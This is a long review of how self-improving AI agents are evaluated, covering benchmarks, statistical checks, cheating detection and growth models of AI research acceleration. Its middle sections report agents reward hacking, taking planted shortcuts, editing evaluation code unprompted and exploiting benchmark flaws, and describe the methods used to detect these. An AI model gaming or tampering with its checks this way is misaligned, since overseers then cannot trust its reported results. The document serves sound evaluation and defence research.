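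The original model scored 35.38%. Of the 27 agents listed, seven submitted a better model, two matched the original score exactly, and 18 made the model worse or failed to submit a working one. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the best result, 44.53%. Claude Opus 5 reached 42.20% after finding that the model left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early document searches and training it specifically on that error. GPT-6 Astra fine-tuned several checkpoints and blended them. This improved the model's results on narrow arithmetic and modelling exercises, but its final score of 35.46% was higher than the original by less than the value of one question.

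Claude Fable 5.1 trained two add-ons, found that neither produced better answers, and discarded both. It then submitted the original weights with better instructions and scored 39.99%, more than nearly all the agents that submitted newly trained weights.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) covers more of the development process. The data company Scale built the benchmark with about 60 researchers, who contributed 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. Each task provides a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100. The agent can check its progress with a validation script, but it is scored on a hidden test in a separate environment. The score is the percentage by which the agent closes the gap between the baseline and the best possible result. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% closes 63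 of the 89 points between the baseline and 100%, so it scores 71%.

Tasks go through eight rounds of screening. In one, agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task, and the developers fix every exploit that works. In another, a model checks the record of every trial run for rule violations before the run's score counts. Human reviewers make the final decision on each task.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average of the 13 models tested, at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Yi and Gosai attribute much of the shortfall to the agents' behaviour, including stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. PostTrainBench's agents had also stopped early. Vals AI prevents early stopping by running each agent until its time is up, but the choice of experiments still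 matters. On Vals AI's task of training a small language model from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and did clearly worse than Claude Fable 5.1, which ran 47.

Yi and Gosai reasonably conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet", but the scores alone do not show how far away it is. The reviewers accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models, which partly explains the low averages. The scores also do not show how much of the gap an expert would close with the same 12 hours of computing.

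The "best possible" score can also be out of reach. For some tasks it is zero loss, or perfect prediction, which no language model can achieve on ordinary text. On Vals AI's task, Claude Fable 5.2 reduced the small model's loss from 1.370 to 0.823 bits per byte, beating a human result from 2019 of 0.85, though under somewhat different conditions. That closes 71% of the gap to Vals AI's estimate of the lowest possible loss, 0.6, but only 40% of the gap to zero. The 6.2% may therefore understate what agents can do in pre-training, and scores for different areas are hard to compare.

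Comparisons between models on the same tasks avoid these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 29.7%. Two models are too few to establish a rate of progress, and with three attempts per task, some of the difference could be chance. But the average covers 45 tasks, which makes it much broader than a single benchmark, and closing nearly five more points of the gap in about a month means that any fixed estimate of what agents cannot do will soon be out of date.

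### Objectives that are no longer worth pursuing

Shi and colleagues' system replaced a poor proxy for the leaderboard score, but it could not judge whether the leaderboard score was worth raising. A loop can have accurate measurements, varied proposals and stable training, and still optimise something that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in".

A loop could keep speeding up a kernel for an operation that the company's next models will not use. Held-out tests would confirm every speedup, and P and T would rise together, so the loop would not be stalling, regressing or gaming its proxy. The work would still be worthless. A monitoring program can detect falling diversity or a widening gap between two scores, but nothing in the loop's own records would show this problem.

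Direct evidence of this failure is scarce. Chen and colleagues describe agents that rediscovered results in simulated physics but defended explanations that their own data contradicted. They also describe a system for sharing records of failed research, which sped up later work but could keep a capable agent close to what earlier agents had tried. In Vals AI's data-compression task, Claude Opus 5 spent much of its budget elaborating one family of models after the gains had become small, and later wrote that it should have switched to a neural approach sooner. These agents held on to a method or an explanation for too long, but their objectives remained sensible. Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding agents that pursue a pointless objective, because the benchmark sets the objective and an agent that correctly decided the task was pointless would score zero.

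Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into two abilities. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can test. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic on a benchmark built from 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated. The second is thinking of worthwhile questions and noticing when an old one has stopped being useful. Chen and colleagues found no measure of this second ability.

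They argue that a closed loop cannot detect an outdated objective, because that requires a viewpoint outside the loop's own criteria. This is true of a loop that sees only its own score, but a closed loop can receive outside information. The loop that optimises kernels could check which operations the company's current models use, which could expose an outdated objective just as the leaderboard exposed the fault in Shi and colleagues' internal score. Someone still has to decide which measure overrides the others, and that measure can go out of date too. People currently do this work for benchmarks. Rank and colleagues plan to replace PostTrainBench's target benchmarks as agents master them, and to add newer base models as companies release them.

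## Telling real improvement from noise, overfitting and cheating

A loop's score can rise because of luck, overfitting, extra computing power or cheating, as well as real improvement. An investigator can rule out the other causes one at a time, starting with luck, because a gain that disappears on a second run needs no other explanation.

### Repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a coding agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three models in two harnesses with two sampling settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most likely next token, because the software that runs large models is not perfectly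 repeatable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different solutions.

If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ points, detecting a true gain of δ points takes about

n = 16σ²/δ²

runs of each agent, by the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gain. With σ at 1.5, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a 2-point gain takes 9 runs and a 1-point gain takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two figures from a power analysis of such runs. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points after running each agent once, which is too little to show that anything improved.

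Repeated runs establish only that a score is stable. An agent that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

### Luck in choosing a winner

A loop makes the problem worse because it tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose it produces 80 agents, each with a true success rate of exactly 50%, and scores each on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is

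√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 58.6% although it is no better than the others. The apparent gain depends on how many agents the loop has tried.

| Agents tried | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 55.4% |
| 20 | 56.6% |
| 40 | 57.6% |
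| 80 | 58.6% |

A chart of the best score so far would show quick early gains followed by diminishing returns, much like the chart of a real loop, even though no agent improved.

Retesting the winner on 200 new tasks removes the illusory gain. Its expected score falls to 50%, because the luck that got it selected on the old tasks does not carry over. The retest still has a standard error of 3.5 points, but it is as likely to score the winner too low as too high. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks would be a weaker check, because those tasks may happen to suit it.

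Luck cannot produce very large gains. To score 80%, one of these agents would have to score 8.5 standard errors above its true rate, and the chance of that happening to any of the 80 is far below one in a trillion. Noise therefore does not explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%. Its 11-point lead over the version without self-modification is less certain. If both final agents attempted 200 tasks, the lead is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference. It is probably real, but repeating both searches would give better evidence, because two runs of the same search can also produce different results.

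*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found this kind of luck in published methods for designing harnesses. The methods chose harnesses by their accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, with three attempts at each question. The chosen harnesses' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 competition. The 2025 questions may be harder, but a simple majority vote, which no search had selected, lost only about 5% and beat all the chosen harnesses on those questions. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen harnesses ten times on the 2024 questions, the scores were lower than the searches had reported.

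Reducing the standard deviation on this competition to half a point would take about 60 attempts at each question, 20 times the usual number. Rather than test every candidate this thoroughly, Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, which tests every candidate briefly and retests only the most promising. Retesting the top 20% takes about half the resources of giving every candidate the longer test.

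A larger experiment, in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports this approach. It ran searches of 80 proposals each on four reading and instruction-following benchmarks. After a warm-up, each new harness attempted only 60 of the 300 search tasks. After the search, further rounds of testing cut the finalists to 30, 15, 8 and finally one. With one search system, the chosen harnesses averaged 70.8% on separate test tasks, compared with 69.1% without the final rounds. Testing every harness on all 300 tasks gave 69.7% and cost about twice as much. Results varied a good deal between runs, so partial testing followed by final rounds may be no better than full testing, but it was at least as good on every benchmark.

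Luo and colleagues also recommend testing rival agents on the same tasks. If two agents attempt k shared tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / k

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of each agent's results on single tasks and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Agents descended from the same program tend to fail the same tasks, so the covariance is positive. For two agents with 50% success rates, 60 tasks each and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points with shared tasks and 9.1 points with different ones.

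### Held-out tests

Testing on new tasks also reveals overfitting, which repeating runs does not. In *MLE-bench*, a collection of machine learning competitions, agents choose their final entry by its score on validation data, and a hidden test then determines whether it earns a medal. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of entries with medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to noise, agents gaming the scores they report, and the use of the same validation data both to guide the search and to pick the final entry.

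Better validation could recover at most the 9 to 13 points. Part of that difference is luck, because picking the entry with the best test score and then reporting that score repeats the mistake in the 80-agent example.

For the same reason, a held-out test loses its value with use. A developer who runs all 80 agents on the held-out tasks and reports the best result recreates the 8.6-point illusion. Luo and colleagues avoided this by dividing each benchmark into 300 tasks for the search, 150 for auditing the search, and about 300 used only to score the final choice.

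A held-out test also misses cheating if it shares the practice tasks' flaw, as in Poolside's case.

### A baseline with the same computing budget

A gain confirmed by held-out testing may still have nothing to do with the loop's design. The best of eighty attempts at a problem will usually beat a single attempt, even if no attempt learns from earlier ones. A fair baseline therefore uses the same model, budget and starting information, but cannot modify itself.

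Gideoni and colleagues compared complex search systems with two simple baselines. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, the second baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on six, and the first did so on four. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks in another benchmark.

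Starting information matters as much as the budget. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem includes expert hints. With that prompt, the system found the best known arrangement in all three runs. With a plain prompt, it did so in one of three. If only one system in a comparison had the hints, the experts' contribution would look like an advantage of its search method.

Luo and colleagues ran a related test in which they withheld all scores during the search. ShinkaEvolve proposed 80 programs without this feedback, and the researchers then used the testing rounds to pick one. The chosen programs averaged 67.8%, only two points less than when the system saw scores throughout the search. Taking the last program without testing averaged 50.4%, so most of the benefit came from choosing among the proposals afterwards. Feedback mattered more for a second system, AdaEvolve, which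 averaged 64.0% without scores and 70.9% with them.

These results do not show that feedback and self-modification are generally useless. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, and a method that looks no better than a baseline at $20 could do better at $20,000. AlphaEvolve did clearly better when it could build on earlier programs. But without a baseline given the same budget, a high score may owe as much to the model and the budget as to the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison has this problem because its two budgets were unequal.

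An equal-budget baseline also cannot establish that a gain is legitimate, since random sampling can find a flaw in the evaluator too.

### Other abilities and the gap over time

A loop can pass these checks and still have damaged something they don't measure. To detect this, developers can keep a separate set of tests that the loop never optimises, covering areas such as general knowledge, safety and the variety of the model's answers. Such tests would have shown that the coding agent had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

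Results for each ability should be reported separately, because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. But running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If 20 abilities have not changed and each has an independent test with a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Using new tasks to retest the abilities that appear to have declined settles most of these cases. Declines in abilities that nobody thought to test can still be missed.

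Developers learn most from the gap between the proxy score and the held-out score when they track it from round to round. A constant gap may only mean that the held-out tasks are harder, but a widening gap means that further gains in P are bringing smaller and smaller gains in T. The gap widened in the Weco AI study of kernels and, within a single round, in A-Evolve-Training.

Small changes in the gap between practice and held-out scores mean little, because both scores contain sampling error. With 200 tasks in each test and scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 5 points. A gap that widens steadily over several rounds is better evidence of a real difference than one bad round. Even then, the gap alone can't show whether the cause is memorised answers, an exploit or a legitimate change that helps only on the practice tasks.

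### Stalls and temporary plateaus

When scores stop rising, the loop may have stalled, or noise may be hiding slow progress. One test is to fit a straight line to the recent scores and calculate a confidence interval for its slope. For n equally spaced rounds, each with an independent standard error of s, the standard error of the slope is

s / √( n(n² − 1) / 12 )

With s at 3.5 points and ten rounds, the standard error of the slope is 0.39 points per round. Even if the fitted line is perfectly flat, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.8, so the loop could still be gaining more than 7 points every ten rounds. After 20 rounds, the interval shrinks to about ±0.3. Calling the plateau a stall is justified only when the top of the interval is below the smallest gain per round that would matter.

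The trend line should go through the scores of each round's new agents, not the best score so far, which cannot fall and flattens out even when every agent is equally good.

A narrow interval around zero shows that the loop has stopped improving under its current conditions. To test whether those conditions are the problem, a developer can use more computing power to run the loop for longer, generate more candidates in each round or restart it from an earlier version. On PostTrainBench, one agent levelled off halfway through the time limit while another kept improving, so one agent's limit need not be the limit of the task.

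If extra computing doesn't raise the score, the evaluator may be at fault. The developer can test saved versions from before and during the plateau on harder or newly written tasks. If the later versions do better, the loop was still making progress that the old test could not measure.

Changing the evaluator can also get a stalled loop improving again. One of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, the uncertainty inequality, is to find the lowest possible value of a mathematical bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The earlier limit came from how people had posed the problem, although four methods agreeing on a value had looked like strong evidence of a hard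 limit.

### Reviewing transcripts

Scores alone rarely show whether an agent cheated, but the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, often does. Transcripts are hard to review because there is so much to read. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, generates thousands of them during its evaluations, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses AI models to do most of the reading when it checks transcripts for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system flags a transcript if the average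 is at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security challenges | Found the solution online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the code | 2 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a general fix | 5 by o4-mini |
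| CVE-Bench, 15 security tasks | Caused the required effect without using the specified weakness | Several models, on several tasks |

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, though failed attempts were much more common. The five cases by o4-mini are 1% of its tasks, which is less than the difference Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI warns that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

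CAISI does not report how often its reviewers missed cheating or raised false alarms. Checking flagged cases by hand removes false alarms from the results but does not find cheating in the transcripts that the system passed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and then refining the criteria. False alarms became less common when reviewers could see the intended solution, and also when the agents' instructions stated the rules more clearly. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and restricts security evaluations to approved websites, which prevents some cheating but rules out some legitimate research.

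In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest that people read some transcripts themselves, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also recommend checking AI reviewers' verdicts against human judgement, because AI reviewers are better at spotting explicit signs of cheating than subtle ones.

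Reading transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents did unexpectedly badly on security challenges, and the transcripts showed that some had refused to take key steps they considered too dangerous. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of the refusals but missed others.

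Some public leaderboards now require this kind of review. Submitters to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, must provide the transcript of every successful attempt, and an AI judge examines them all. Attempts that exploit a loophole score zero, though submitters can appeal. The policy followed several incidents, including one in which a company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. A search only for misbehaviour by the model could have missed this, because people had done the cheating.

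### Planted shortcuts

Reviewers of ordinary transcripts do not know how much cheating there was to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with an optional shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one.

In the first task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The number to predict is the sum of a learnable pattern (40% of the variation), an offset specific to that entity (40%) and noise (20%). An agent that learns only the pattern leaves 60% of the variation unexplained. Averaging the entity's other rows cuts this to about 25%, but doesn't help on the hidden test, where every entity is new. The second task contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent should report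 that there is nothing to learn.

| Task | Share of runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Rows from the same entity | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of test rows | 72.5% |
| Random labels | 16.3% |
| All tasks | 57.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

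The overall figure does not mean that agents knowingly cheated 57% of the time, because in half of the runs the instructions asked for the best public score and did not warn that new data would contain new entities. Averaging an entity's other rows was a sensible way to follow those instructions. The other runs are more troubling because their instructions explicitly ruled out gains from duplicated data or overlapping entities, yet the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that reduction. Having agents assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help.

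*BAITBENCH* also provides some of the better evidence on AI reviewers. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from another company gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. On 25 cases that people had also labelled, each judge matched the human verdict in 76%. Prasad and colleagues mostly chose difficult cases, so the judges are probably more accurate on typical ones. But 25 cases are too few to estimate separate rates of false alarms and misses.

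The judges could also see the hidden test scores, which made their job much easier than that of a reviewer with only a transcript. In 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned the method. In the rest, a reviewer would have had to notice the problem in the code or in the agent's pattern of experiments.

### Locked evaluation files

Some cheating is easier to prevent than to detect. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) had agents improve three small machine learning programs in a workspace that also contained the evaluation code. It compared the score from the agent's copy of that code with the score from a clean copy outside the workspace.

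Agents tried to change the evaluation code in about half of the runs, without being told to. Taking the score from the clean copy reduced successful tampering to zero. The added checks lengthened a typical run by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent made no changes, they added about 2%, and the detector raised no false alarms.

Both the 50% rate and the lack of false alarms call for caution. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, and the rate was the same with both language models, so one design may have edited the file almost every time and the other almost never. The models were small and old, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and any edit to the evaluation file counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The control agent edited nothing, so the lack of false alarms does not show whether the detector would wrongly flag an honest agent with a legitimate reason to edit.

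The results from scripted attacks are more general. These attacks always succeeded when the workspace was unprotected. Locking the evaluation code stopped tampering but still let programs train on the test data, while blocking access to the test data prevented that training but not tampering. Using both protections together stopped both attacks.

### Automated searches for flaws

A developer can also look for loopholes before any agent finds them. RSI Bench has agents try to break each grader during screening, and BenchJack, a system described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), does this for whole benchmarks. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches for eight types of flaw, such as poor separation between agent and evaluator. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure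 to see what score it gets.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. Its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and SkillsBench, without solving a single task, which confirms that the flaws they used are real. Many of the other flaws affect only one task or would be harmless on their own, so the successful exploits are stronger evidence of the benchmarks' weakness than the total number of flaws.

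BenchJack could study the evaluator's code and had only the goal of beating it, so these results show what is possible rather than what ordinary agents have done. Still, a high score on these benchmarks is not enough to rule out cheating. Someone also has to inspect the transcripts or the winning program. Zhang and colleagues did inspect the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, which is one reason to trust its result on SWE-bench.

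The flaws were harder to fix than to find. Patches written by another AI agent stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched the patched benchmarks. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two. These four benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the evaluator. Patches did little on benchmarks where the agent and evaluator shared an environment, and Wang and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks need to be redesigned.

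### Problems that remain

All these audits are weakest against exploits nobody has thought of. CAISI's reviewers have an "other" category for unfamiliar kinds of cheating, but the examples that make them reliable describe familiar kinds. Agreement among several AI reviewers is only partly reassuring, because models with similar training may overlook the same things. Tests with planted shortcuts measure only how well reviewers find the shortcuts researchers thought to plant.

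An agent can also cheat while respecting every declared limit, by exploiting a weak definition of success (*BenchShield*, 2026). For example, it can use only permitted files and commands to write a program that passes inadequate tests but does not do the job. Software that monitors the limits cannot detect this, because recognizing the failure requires someone to understand the task.

Indirect contamination is difficult to detect because filters that look for matching text miss altered test questions. Prasad and colleagues review evidence that such questions reach training data through rewording or through datasets that other people built from the benchmark. An agent may download one of these datasets without identifying its source. Questions written after the model's training data ends are safer, which is why Gideoni and colleagues used the 2025 mathematics competition. But new questions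 may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a drop in the score is ambiguous.

The most serious gap is in work that has no trustworthy held-out measure. When agents write scientific papers, for example, AI reviewers are quick, but a self-improving agent can learn to raise their scores without writing better papers. Human experts are slow and expensive. Suppose experts judge 50 papers from an early version of an agent and 50 from a late one, and accept about half overall. The standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is 10 percentage points, so even a measured improvement of 15 points could easily be luck.

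## Putting stalls, regressions and proxy gaming into growth models

Audits can show that a loop's past gains were real, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the gains will continue and how quickly. Most forecasts of AI speeding up AI research use growth models that economists developed to study how research effort improves technology. Stalls, regressions and proxy gaming affect different parts of these models, so some only delay an acceleration while others can prevent it.

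### Gains per round

The simplest model makes each round's gain a fixed fraction, q, of the gain before it. If the first gain is g and q is below 1, the total approaches

g + gq + gq² + … = g / (1 − q)

If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is q = 0.7 times the one before, the gains are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on, and their total approaches 33. The limit is 100 when q is 0.9 and 200 when q is 0.95. If q is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

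The forecast is therefore most sensitive to q when q is near 1, where short experiments reveal little about its value. By the third round, the gain per round is 8.1 points if q is 0.9 and 10 points if q is 1, a difference well within the noise of a 200-task test.

Many published loops seem to be well below 1. R-Zero's 4B model, for example, made most of its gains in the first round. But test scores can exaggerate such slowdowns because they cannot go above 100%. Growth models instead use a quantity with no fixed maximum, usually software efficiency, which doubles when the same computers can do twice as much AI work.

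The series also leaves out time. Ten equal gains are slow progress if each takes a year, but very fast progress if each takes half as long as the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for time by including the delay before a more capable AI makes research more productive. The standard economic model makes the speed of progress depend on research effort.

### The research equation

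Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a common form of this model. In simplified notation,

dS/dt = a · E^λ · S^(1−β)

where S is the level of software, E is research effort and a is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

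The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Rearranging the equation and adding up progress over time shows that S^β grows in proportion to the running total of E^λ. If effort grows steadily, doubling cumulative effort multiplies that total by 2^λ, so software improves by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labour, so E is proportional to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

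growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of effort then yields more than one doubling of software, which is more than enough to double effort again. If r is below 1, AI still helps, but progress slows.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are λ = 0.3, after an adjustment for fixed computing power, and r = 1.2, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. If r were 0.8 instead, each would take 5% longer.

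Each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last, so the doubling times form a shrinking series, like the gains above, and add up to only 29 times the first one. The equation therefore predicts infinitely good software after a finite time. Because this is impossible, Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling. In their simulations, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, progress stops accelerating after about seven doublings, when software is more than 100 times as efficient as at the start.

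They estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They estimate a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Estimates of r

Their median of 1.2 comes from one measurement and five adjustments.

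| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

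The adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by 70%, so whether r is above or below 1 depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden's range is 0.4 to 3.6.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits r into returns on efficiency and returns on capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

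Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that draw from these uncertainties, progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of them. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Progress accelerates indefinitely in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

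Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They do not assume that AI already does all the research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

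They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the last term at 6.5. If the return is 1, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

Benchmark results such as RSI Bench's do not convert directly into that percentage, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with AI. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that speedup is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a speedup of more than nine times.

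The 9% would exceed the threshold under another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which algorithms improve tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% may be too high, though, because they think staff very probably overestimated the speedup, and faster human work does not raise total research effort by the same proportion. But they also expect each extra point to have a growing effect, so a past average can understate the current value.

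All three estimates of r are near 1, but they draw on overlapping studies of past progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. If r is near 1, even a modest correction for failed or false progress could change the forecast.

### Compute as a bottleneck

The derivation above assumes that more AI researchers mean more research. But they also need computing power to test their ideas, and copying an AI does not create more chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

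Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1, but only twofold if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could not more than double research effort. Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1, which is why their λ of 0.6 becomes 0.3 in the calculations above.

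Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, an r above 1 is no longer enough to keep progress accelerating. Improvements would have to become easier to find as software got better. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then already produce an intelligence explosion.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable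 from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all. The two results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper while a near-full-sized experiment became more expensive.

These data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, but the second estimate is meant to show how companies chose that number. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be badly off.

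Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs. If compute stayed fixed, AI researchers might discover better algorithms that their company could not yet fully use.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the nonprofit evaluator METR on the paper of the same name, reviews bottlenecks in data, experiments and compute. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion is fair, given that estimates range from easy substitution to none.

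### Stalls and wasted rounds

A stall in one method acts like a ceiling on one part of S, much as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could shorten Gemini's training only slightly. If two processes each make up half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, progress speeds up at first, but even cutting that process's cost to zero would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

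Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the AI to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Once those are gone, more hours of picking do not help, but a more capable model could presumably reach the higher ones. A plateau for one generation of models therefore need not limit the next.

Lowering r every time a method stalls would also count the same problem twice, because historical estimates of r come from research in which methods kept stalling and people kept replacing them. A forecaster has reason to lower r for AI-run research only if AI is worse than people at replacing stalled methods. The PostTrainBench agents nearly always kept their first strategy, which is evidence that AI has been worse at this.

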